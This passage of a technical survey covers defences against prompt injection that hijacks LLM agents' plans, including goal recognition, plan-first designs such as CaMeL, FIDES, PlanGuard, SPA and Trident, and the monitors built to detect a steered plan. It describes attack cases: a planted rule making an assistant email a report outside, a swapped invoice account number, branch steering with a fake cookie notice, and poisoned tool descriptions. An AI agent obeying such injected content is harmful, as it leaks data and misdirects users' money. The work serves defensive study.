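The definition already requires the action to serve the user, and the condition in brackets is always true when it does, so the condition adds nothing. The formula permits the payment instruction unless the data-flow rules forbid the website from supplying that value. The defender would need a separate rule for each argument, since the same website may legitimately determine which ingredients the assistant buys.

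The removal test can't settle such cases either. Every step in a plan that uses `read_any` may be needed for the user's goal, but the plan also obtains the permission the attacker needs. Removing `read_any` from the available tools, as in goal recognition design, would solve this particular problem before the agent makes a plan.

### Has anyone redesigned an agent's tools this way?

As of December 2026, no published work seems to apply goal recognition design to language-model agents. Kasumba and colleagues extended it to people who don't act optimally. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models as observers but doesn't redesign the environment.

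The closest practical system to goal recognition design is *AgentShield* (2026), which puts fake tools and false credentials among an agent's real ones and restricts the values that some tools accept. An honest agent has no reason to use the fakes, so using one is a sign that somebody has hijacked the agent. The paper doesn't describe this as goal recognition design, but the aim is similar, although AgentShield adds actions rather than removing them as Keren and colleagues do.

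Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) shows when adding a tool would help. Suppose the company gives the office assistant a fake tool that appears to send any report outside in one step. The shortest plan for the attacker's goal is now that single step, which is not in any of the shortest plans for the user's goal, so the wcd falls from 3 to 0. A fake tool that offered no shortcut would leave it at 3. Adding the fake tool doesn't lengthen honest users' tasks, whereas removing `read_any` lengthens some of them. But if the attacker steers the assistant away from the fake tool, the ordinary four-step plan still works and the observer again has to wait for the final send.

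These calculations also assume that the agent takes an optimal route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that experiments in specially designed environments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. It describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

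## Whether learned planners meet the older models' assumptions

The older methods make other assumptions besides optimal behaviour. Most need a correct description of the agent's actions, and some need the agent to act in much the same way each time or to follow the plan it has written. A language-model agent may meet only some of these conditions.

### Near-optimal behaviour

Cost-based goal recognition and worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) both assume that an agent takes an optimal or near-optimal route to its goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* tested how well models plan on 360 new tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and routing trucks, and used a program to check every plan. It then repeated the test with random strings in place of the names of all actions, facts and objects.

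| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, but this doesn't explain its strong result. It failed only seven tasks in the four domains it never recognised, the same number as in the four it did. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* says that planning performance collapses when names are disguised, but this is no longer true of the best models.

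Names still affect how well weaker models plan. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), the older model o4-mini succeeded on 60% of tasks with disguised names, and on 98% after the researchers asked it to translate the names back. Someone who controls the names of an agent's tools may therefore be able to make the agent plan worse.

These results show that models can find valid plans, but the comparison didn't require the plans to be short, and classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest one. In the block tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the target from scratch. Suppose A is on B, B is on C and C is on D, with E alone on the table, and the goal is to move A onto E and leave the rest of the tower standing. The shortest plan takes two actions, lifting A off B and placing it on E. Gemini's strategy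 takes 12. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method would eliminate the true goal at the second action, when the agent puts A on the table. Their 2010 method would keep it, but would favour any goals that require taking the whole tower apart.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* directly measured how often GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, wasted moves when crossing grids one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids 97% of its moves were optimal, and on 15-by-15 grids 79% were. If the errors were independent, ten consecutive moves would all be optimal 76% of the time on the small grids and 9% of the time on the large ones.

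The errors also followed a pattern. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The rationality parameter β can't represent this, because it makes all detours of the same cost equally likely. An observer who sets β from the average error rate will treat a detour to the key as more suspicious than it is. A model trained on the agent's actual mistakes, like the one Kasumba and colleagues built for people, would suit such an agent better.

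### Stability between runs

Any comparison of plans needs a baseline from runs without an attack. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan's similarity score for the order of tool calls is 1 minus the plan change that Wang used in *PlanFlip*, so the two sets of results are easy to compare:

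| Type of request | Plan change between two runs | Agreement between arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.13 | 0.69 |

On average, two unattacked runs of an ambiguous request differ by slightly more than the 0.2 that the false reviewer rule causes in the office example. This difference also depends on the model, ranging from 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.29 for Llama 3.3 70B. Wang's unattacked runs differed by 0 to 0.40, so a defender can't reuse a threshold set for another agent.

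The models varied their arguments more than their choice of tools. Much of this variation was harmless, such as writing "alice" instead of "Alice", and it didn't predict whether a run would succeed. But when a defender splits a tool by its arguments, as in the office example, any variation in those arguments also changes the plan. A defender should therefore split tools only by arguments that affect security, such as the recipient.

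Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two tool calls, and suggests a monitor that compares only those calls with a reference run. Such a monitor would catch much ordinary variation but could easily miss an attack. In the office example, the plan that leaks the report can match an honest one until the fourth call. Most of Yagubyan's tasks needed only two or three calls, so runs had few later calls where they could diverge.

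An agent can behave differently from run to run even when its model's temperature is set to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that a small difference in one tool result can lead the agent to take different actions, and a real mailbox changes from day to day. The paper also reports that training an agent with a reward for consistency makes its behaviour vary less. But a consistent agent can still be wrong, and it could be manipulated in the same way every time.

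Yagubyan's models are now old, but *ARIA* (2026) used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to run six tests of a car's infotainment system five times each. Three tests gave the same outcome every time, and two others gave the same outcome in four runs out of five. Most of the variation came from runs that failed to finish. The plan can vary even when the outcome is stable. One test passed all five times, but the number of calls to the model varied, with a mean of 17.6 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

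A detector that uses a library of normal behaviour, like Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's, would also raise false alarms about an unstable agent, because the agent keeps doing tasks in legitimate ways that the library doesn't contain.

### A known model of the actions

Every method that uses a planner needs each action's preconditions and effects. A language-model agent's tools usually come with only a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. The model can learn from these how to call a tool, but not exactly which facts the call will change.

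A company could add the missing information for a tool that sends email. Doing this for a search tool is harder, because nobody knows what the search will find until the agent runs it. Other people also change the mailbox while the agent works, which classical planning doesn't allow for. This is harder still for coding agents, since one command-line tool can run almost any program.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, had the simpler aim of sorting a coding agent's actions into phases such as reading files, reproducing a bug and editing code. Even this required a program that searched code the agent had written and run on the spot for signs that it was a test. The program's labels for 320 actions agreed almost perfectly with those of two people, but the sample included only the first action of each phase, which may be easier to label than later ones. Labels like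 these are enough for a plan library, which mainly needs each action matched to a step, but a planner also needs a description of what the action does.

If the defender's model leaves out one of an action's effects, these methods can give wrong results without any sign of an error. Suppose `read_any` also loads pictures from the web, and an attacker can get the assistant to put the report's text into a picture's address. The report then leaves the company without `send_ext`. The model still treats `send_ext` as necessary for the attack, so the landmark score, the wcd and the test that removes one action at a time are all wrong.

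An observer's model of the environment may be correct and still differ from the agent's. In the GPT-OSS-20B study, a small network was trained to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. A cost-based observer would judge such a move wasteful, even though it fits the agent's picture of the grid. But the reconstructions were rough, and the agent's moves overall fitted the real grid better (87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%), so some of the 58% may be due to chance.

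### Whether the agent follows its written plan

Liu and colleagues labelled the actions to find out how closely coding agents follow a plan. They analysed 21,120 trajectories from four models that were fixing bugs in real software. The standard instructions gave the agent four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The agent's compliance is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

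Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds unplanned phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is about 0.63.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small carried out the four phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped or reordered phases. When the plan put the patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of the standard workflow, presumably because they had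 learned it in training.

Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, so the plan did have some influence. The researchers wrote that plan, and an agent might follow its own plan more closely. But the agents in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* often abandoned plans they had declared themselves.

Written instructions have a similarly uneven effect. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) studied the files in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project. On average, Copilot complied with 66.0% of the instructions, Claude Code with 52.2% and Codex with 51.2%. The failures were concentrated in instructions that the agents almost never followed. Agents followed rules about code style more often than rules about testing and process, which are more like the steps of a plan. Most checks were lenient, so true compliance may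 be lower.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how a plan affects a model's internal activity. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan for a simulated household task, then replayed the same actions with and without the request and plan in the conversation. The difference in internal activity fell from 0.453 before the first action to 0.110 before the second. The drop doesn't prove that the model forgot the plan, because the first action and the reasoning behind it may have carried parts of the plan into both versions. In Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

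Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when a program deletes old messages to save space. Success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%, and it was 20.7% when the program kept the plan and deleted the rest. The agent apparently needed the record of what had happened more than the plan. The researchers no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

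A defender who checks only the written plan may approve steps that the agent never takes and miss others that it adds. An attacker can also fail, because changing the plan doesn't always change the agent's actions. *PlanFlip* measured changes to the plan, so its figures may overstate how much the attacks would change an agent's actions.

Departures from the plan also weaken two inferences that early plan recognisers relied on. Goldman, Geib and Miller treated a missing step as evidence against a goal, but a coding agent that doesn't reproduce a bug may still be trying to fix it. An observer who sees a patch also can't conclude that the agent reproduced the bug earlier without being observed. An observer can still infer hidden steps when the environment enforces the order, as when the office assistant must read the report before summarising it.

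### Plans inside the network

Some agents, such as Browser-use, never write down a whole plan. A defender who could read the plan from the network's internal activity could check it before the agent acts, without inferring the goal from earlier steps. The best evidence that this is possible comes from studies of neural networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The networks learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

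*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted which direction the player would next enter from and which direction a box would next leave in. These predicted directions often joined up into complete routes. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

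To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its activity on levels with a short route and a long one, trying to make it choose the long route, which it normally avoided. The edits worked 90% to 99% of the time for the player's route and 56% to 81% for a box's route, depending on the layer. Random edits of similar size worked at most 34% of the time.

A similar network in Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, represented its actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then read this network's plan without probes. They identified 59 channels, each a grid of values matching the board, that stored future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same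 to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Strengthening the connections that extend a route also let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

Reading the plan is relatively easy here because the network's layout matches the board, so the plan for each square has a fixed location. Language models have no such layout, and the results for them are weaker. A decoder predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move on the grids correctly 66% of the time, but it got all of the next five moves right only about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Editing a single layer didn't change the agent's behaviour. Only edits to all layers at once did.

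Studies of text generation also show that a readable plan may not control what the model does. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the rhyme of a couplet's second line in a model's activity at the end of the first. They could read it there in the largest models of three families, but that activity affected the rhyme the model wrote only in Gemma-3-27B. When they replaced the activity at that point with activity from a different couplet, Gemma switched to the other couplet's rhyme up to 63% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did.

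In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test. They say a model has a plan only if it represents a future word, and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the text leading up to it. Qwen-3 14B passed on short sentences, for example by preparing the word "accountant" and so writing "an" instead of "a". In couplets, they could often change the rhyme, but the rest of the line did not adapt to fit it. The model seemed to have a goal without a plan for reaching it. Larger models planned more often, but Hanna and Ameisen tested none above 14 billion parameters in this way.

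Tool calls are closer to what a defender needs. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activity over a few requests for each tool, then used the difference between two tools' averages to push the model from one tool to the other. Across eight models, this produced the chosen tool's name in 56% to 78% of cases, and less often with real tools. A separate program that saw only the user's request predicted the right tool about as well as reading the model's activity did, so the activity may mostly have reflected the topic of the request. The researchers also failed to control the value of an argument, which in a real mail tool would include the recipient.

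A model may also choose a tool before it writes the reasoning that appears to justify the choice. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tests this by suppressing or adding the internal signal for a tool call and observing how the reasoning changes. If the choice comes first, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may see a justification instead of the cause.

A probe that predicts only the next tool would add little to the office assistant's defence, because the program that runs the agent loop can already block `send_ext` without looking inside the model. To warn earlier, the probe would have to detect the planned `send_ext` at least two steps ahead, while the assistant was still searching or reading.

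## 2025–2026: settling the plan before untrusted content is read

In a plan-first architecture, the model must write down its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have changed, so a defender doesn't have to search for the plan inside the model. An ordinary program then carries out the plan exactly as written. Untrusted content can supply values for the plan's steps but can't add a step.

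### CaMeL: the plan as a program

The idea grew out of the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One language model controls the tools but never receives untrusted text, and another, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built this pattern into a complete agent design called CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

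1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter stores this value in a variable, and the planning model never sees it.

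For the office assistant, the program would be `search`, `read_any`, `summarise` and `send_int`, and the quarantined model would write the summary. The false rule about an outside reviewer might appear in the summary, but it can't add `send_ext` to the program because it never reaches the planning model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues use "control-flow integrity" to mean the guarantee that an agent can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan contains branches, untrusted data may determine which one runs but can't create a new one. The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely deceives the quarantined model.

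CaMeL's interpreter also tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before every tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a planner of this kind and proves that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that counts as trusted.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking settings. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in it with comparable task performance. CaMeL makes the agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

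### Labels on everything the agent reads

In May 2025 Costa and colleagues presented FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance, but the surrounding program hides untrusted results from it.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. Data made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it.

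FIDES can then enforce two rules before each tool call:

- An action with real consequences must not depend on untrusted data. The rule can apply to some arguments only, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.
- Information may go only to people whom its label lists as readers.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into anything an outsider can observe. The proof doesn't cover indirect flows, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer something about the secret from the choice. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

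On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with them on. With the rules on, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of tasks, depending on the setting, while the undefended planner completed between 70% and 99%. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues give no cost figures and say they hadn't optimised the design for efficiency.

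### PlanGuard: a reference plan for checking actions

PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng published in April 2026, lets the agent read untrusted content and choose its own steps. A separate planner, which receives only the user's request and the tool definitions, writes a reference set of permitted actions. PlanGuard compares each of the agent's actions with this set:

- If the tool and its arguments match an entry, the action goes ahead.
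- If the tool isn't in the set, PlanGuard blocks the action.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

Unlike PlanFlip's reference-plan check, PlanGuard would block an added `send_ext` however long the plan was. But its set of allowed actions has no order and doesn't limit repetition, so PlanGuard would miss an attack that only swaps the order of two sends.

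Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. Its false alarm rate was 1.49% overall. When it blocked every mismatched argument, the rate was 27% in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other.

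The 0% is weak evidence that PlanGuard can do the harder job of judging arguments. *Trident* (2026) points out that InjecAgent pairs user tasks with unrelated attacker goals, so the attacker's tool will seldom be in the reference set. PlanGuard judges arguments with a model that reads them alongside the agent's stated reasoning, and an attacker may have influenced both. Building the reference set takes one extra model call, and judging arguments takes another. Gong and Deng do not report the price of these calls or how many tasks the agent completed.

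### SPA: protection from one request to the next

A plan made from a trusted request can still be manipulated if the planner also reads content the agent stored earlier. *SPA*, from August 2026, addresses this problem. Its planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and repeat.

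A checker then goes through the plan before any step runs, combining labels much as FIDES does. Steps inside a branch also inherit the label of the data that determines whether the branch runs. If an untrusted email determines whether the report goes out, sending it counts as untrusted even when the recipient and text are trusted. If a tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. It doesn't tell the planner why, because an attacker could benefit if the planner kept revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

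SPA stores results with their labels. A later planner receives only a description of each result, including its format, its purpose and the request that produced it. The stored content can reach a tool but not the planner, so attacks like the invented conversation in ElizaOS's memory should not be able to change a plan.

The researchers tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into two to five requests. The table separates the effect of fixing the plan from the effect of the labels.

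| Test | Tasks completed, fixed plan only | Tasks completed, with labels | Attacks succeeded, fixed plan only | Attacks succeeded, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AgentDojo in several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% is two runs out of 949 and probably reflects scoring errors, because SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks. Fixing the plan stopped nearly all the attacks, and adding labels almost halved the number of completed tasks. But the four attacks that succeeded against the fixed plan on AgentDojo were serious. They all came from one banking task and led to three unauthorised transfers and a changed password.

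The test of persistence is weak because these attacks hardly exploited memory. Attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6% when later planners could read the stored content. The paper gives no figures for token use or time taken.

### The right plan and the wrong bank account

An example from *SPA* illustrates what a fixed plan leaves unprotected. On Monday the user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from a supplier, Acme, and keep the details. An attacker has replaced the account number on the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it, and the planner writes a sensible plan:

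1. Retrieve the stored invoice.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount.
3. Pay that amount into that account.

The quarantined model extracts the number correctly and every step is one the user wanted, but the money still goes to the attacker. The attack needs no hidden instruction and never violates control-flow integrity.

Some definitions of security would miss this attack as well. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. Presumably both agents would copy the false account number from the invoice, so the comparison would show no difference.

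CaMeL and FIDES can block the payment if someone has written a rule requiring the account to come from a trusted source. SPA would reject the plan before the first step because of its labels. PlanGuard can confirm that the agent should make a payment but not who should receive it, because its planner has not read the invoice. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation for the request "Pay the bill in the email".

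Blocking the payment also blocks genuine invoices, because a label records where a number came from, not whether it is right. Trident, a design from November 2026, handles a similar case by taking the account number from the company's supplier records. In its example, the email can affect only which of three suppliers on file gets paid and how much, up to $5,000. An attacker could still inflate the bill or have the wrong supplier paid, but couldn't supply a new account.

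### The price in unfinished tasks

Trident's developers ran several of these designs on the same models. They also wrote a benchmark, ReplanInject, with 45 tasks that require the agent to read untrusted content, which determines part of the plan in 43 of them. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1. When a design asked for user approval, the developers granted every request, including requests to carry out the attacker's actions.

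| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: cost per run | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | $0.012 | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0% | $0.034 | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | $0.025 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | $0.026 | 36.6% | 6.5% |
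| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | $0.119 | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL completed about half as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent, although its performance was reported as "comparable" in 2025. The two evaluations used different models, and Trident's developers have a stake in the result, but they used the policies that CaMeL's developers had written for AgentDojo. On ReplanInject, CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

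Trident's lead also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked ReplanInject runs, compared with 64.4% for Trident. No ReplanInject attack would have succeeded against either design if users had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but real users will sometimes approve one.

No AgentDojo attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 even without a defence. Adding CaMeL cut the model's completion rate on that benchmark from 86.6% to 46.4% without preventing any attacks. The researchers avoided the newest models because those resist such attacks. The case for a fixed plan therefore depends less on these scores than on its guarantee, which also covers attacks not yet invented.

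### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

In *Trident*'s main example, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to "take care of what it asks for". No planner can list the steps without knowing what the email contains.

Costa and colleagues let the planner learn a little about hidden content. For example, the planner can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting, then schedule one if the answer is yes. An attacker can force the wrong answer but can't send the planner an instruction. The planner can also limit the answer to a short list of options, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need them.

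Trident counts how much the planner learns. An answer chosen from k options costs log₂ k bits, so asking whether the email contains an invoice costs 1 bit, and asking which of three suppliers sent it costs about 1.58. Learning whether an action succeeded costs another bit if the outcome could depend on hidden content. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for feedback,

number of action sequences the attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β + σ)

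for a given request, given approvals from the user and given random choices by the models. The researchers proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The bound is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences. A single bit is enough for an attack if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits. The budgets never took effect in the main tests, so Trident's results came from hiding the text, restricting the permitted calls and asking the user. On the 18 tasks where the email or other content determined which actions to take, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. The researchers say no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from the attacker's for a request such as "do what Jane's email says".

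*ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict at each step which tools it might plausibly need next, instead of making a full plan. A later check compares the agent's next action with this prediction. The agent predicts before it sees the result of its current action, so an instruction in that result can't influence the prediction, but text the agent read earlier can. The prediction offers no guarantee, because the check uses it only as a reference and not as a list of permitted tools.

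#### Choosing a branch for the agent

A planner can instead prepare for many possible situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes a program with about 40 branches on average, for events such as a cookie notice appearing. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

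An attacker can influence which of the plan's branches the agent follows. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The agent follows its prepared branch for closing such notices and clicks the advertisement, which takes it to the attacker's site. In planning terms, the attacker has supplied a false fact about the current state.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 74 configurations, these attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the CaMeL-based agent and 90.5% against an ordinary one, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection. The paper's proposed design, COBRA, sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may submit. If the plan needs a critical value that no trusted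 source can supply, COBRA asks the user before the agent starts. It blocked every attack in the paper's benchmark and kept 97% of normal task completion. However, it can't verify that a branch's condition is true, and it doesn't limit how often the agent repeats a permitted action.

### Attacks on what the planner trusts

A planner that never reads emails still reads tool descriptions, and a company may install tools that outsiders wrote. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trustworthy. In PlanGuard, a poisoned description could corrupt the reference set as well as the agent's plan.

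SPA has an optional mode that hides the real tool descriptions from the planner. One model invents the tools that the request seems to need, the planner uses those, and another model then matches them to the installed tools. About 75% of runs failed at the matching stage, and only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks succeeded even without labels. The matching model still reads the real descriptions, so an attacker might get a malicious tool chosen by writing a description that looks like a good match.

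COBRA stores a fingerprint of every tool description the user approves and asks for approval again if the description changes. This catches a description that turns malicious later, but not one that was already malicious when the user approved it.

These designs offer less protection against an attacker who can rewrite a stored plan, as in the plan injections against Agent-E. Zingrillo and colleagues assume that the attacker can't modify the committed plan or the interpreter's protected state. Keeping the plan in an interpreter and out of the model's context removes one easy way to tamper with it, but it won't stop someone who has broken into the interpreter. A company could extend COBRA's fingerprints to the plan, store them on a separate system and refuse to run any plan that no longer matches its fingerprint.

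Settling the plan first may not protect an agent whose request is written by another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, and the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary with the instruction inside it. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

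Their solution sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with the two channels, so the failure did occur but was rare.

### Blocking a goal or revealing it

Plan-first designs and the removal of actions in goal recognition design both restrict an agent before it starts. Keren and colleagues remove an action for everyone, keep every goal reachable and rely on an observer to notice which goal the agent is pursuing. A plan-first design sets new limits for each request and is meant to make the attacker's goal unreachable.

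If the user asks the office assistant to send the report to the manager, the permitted actions needn't include `send_ext`. Leaving it out puts the attacker's goal out of reach, so no observer has to recognise that goal. Trident's developers proved more generally that, at every step, the calls the agent may make without the user's approval lie within a set that depends only on trusted inputs. The proof makes no assumption about how the models behave, whereas a low worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) helps only if the agent takes a nearly optimal route. Both approaches need an accurate account of what each tool does.

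Removing an action usually has little effect on honest users, but an attack can still succeed if nobody reacts in time. Enforcement stops the attack without anyone watching, but it left many legitimate tasks unfinished in CaMeL and SPA.

A written program can also provide the early warning that goal recognition design aims for. If the program has no branches, a defender can read where the report will go before the agent acts. If it ends with "send the report outside if it mentions a client, otherwise send it to the manager", the defender has to wait for that branch, and text in the report can determine the outcome. Removing `read_any` would help, because the program would have to call either `read_int` or `read_ext` before it had the report's text. That text then couldn't redirect the report without a visible second reading.

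## 2025–2026: detecting a steered plan from what the agent does

When nobody can fix an agent's plan in advance, a company can watch the agent's actions and try to detect when they stop serving the user. Older goal recognisers did similar work with planners and landmarks. In 2026 researchers tried language models and small networks trained on examples of attacks.

### Language models as goal recognisers

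*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested language models on the problems researchers use to evaluate older methods. Each model received a PDDL description of the actions, the initial state, a list of possible goals and some or all of an agent's actions. It had to score every goal, with scores adding up to 1, and name the highest-scoring goal or goals. The problems came from four planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck, and had about 14 possible goals on average. The baseline was Pereira and colleagues' landmark-based method.

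An answer counts as correct if it includes the true goal, even when several goals tie for first place. A recogniser that always returned the whole list would score 100% accuracy without narrowing down the goal, so the researchers also report precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named. An answer that names four goals, including the true one, earns 25%. The table gives accuracy, with precision in brackets.

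| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% (39%) | 69% (64%) | 99% (89%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% (15%) | 45% (32%) | 79% (66%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% (28%) | 77% (54%) | 97% (94%) |
| GPT-4o | 44% (16%) | 36% (23%) | 45% (32%) |

With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-5.4 looks slightly better than the baseline, but it named 4.6 goals on average, while the baseline named 1.3. GPT-4o, a much older model, was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Ties between goals matter just as much in the office example, where an observer who answered "the manager or the outsider" after every run would have 100% accuracy and 50% precision but would never catch an attack.

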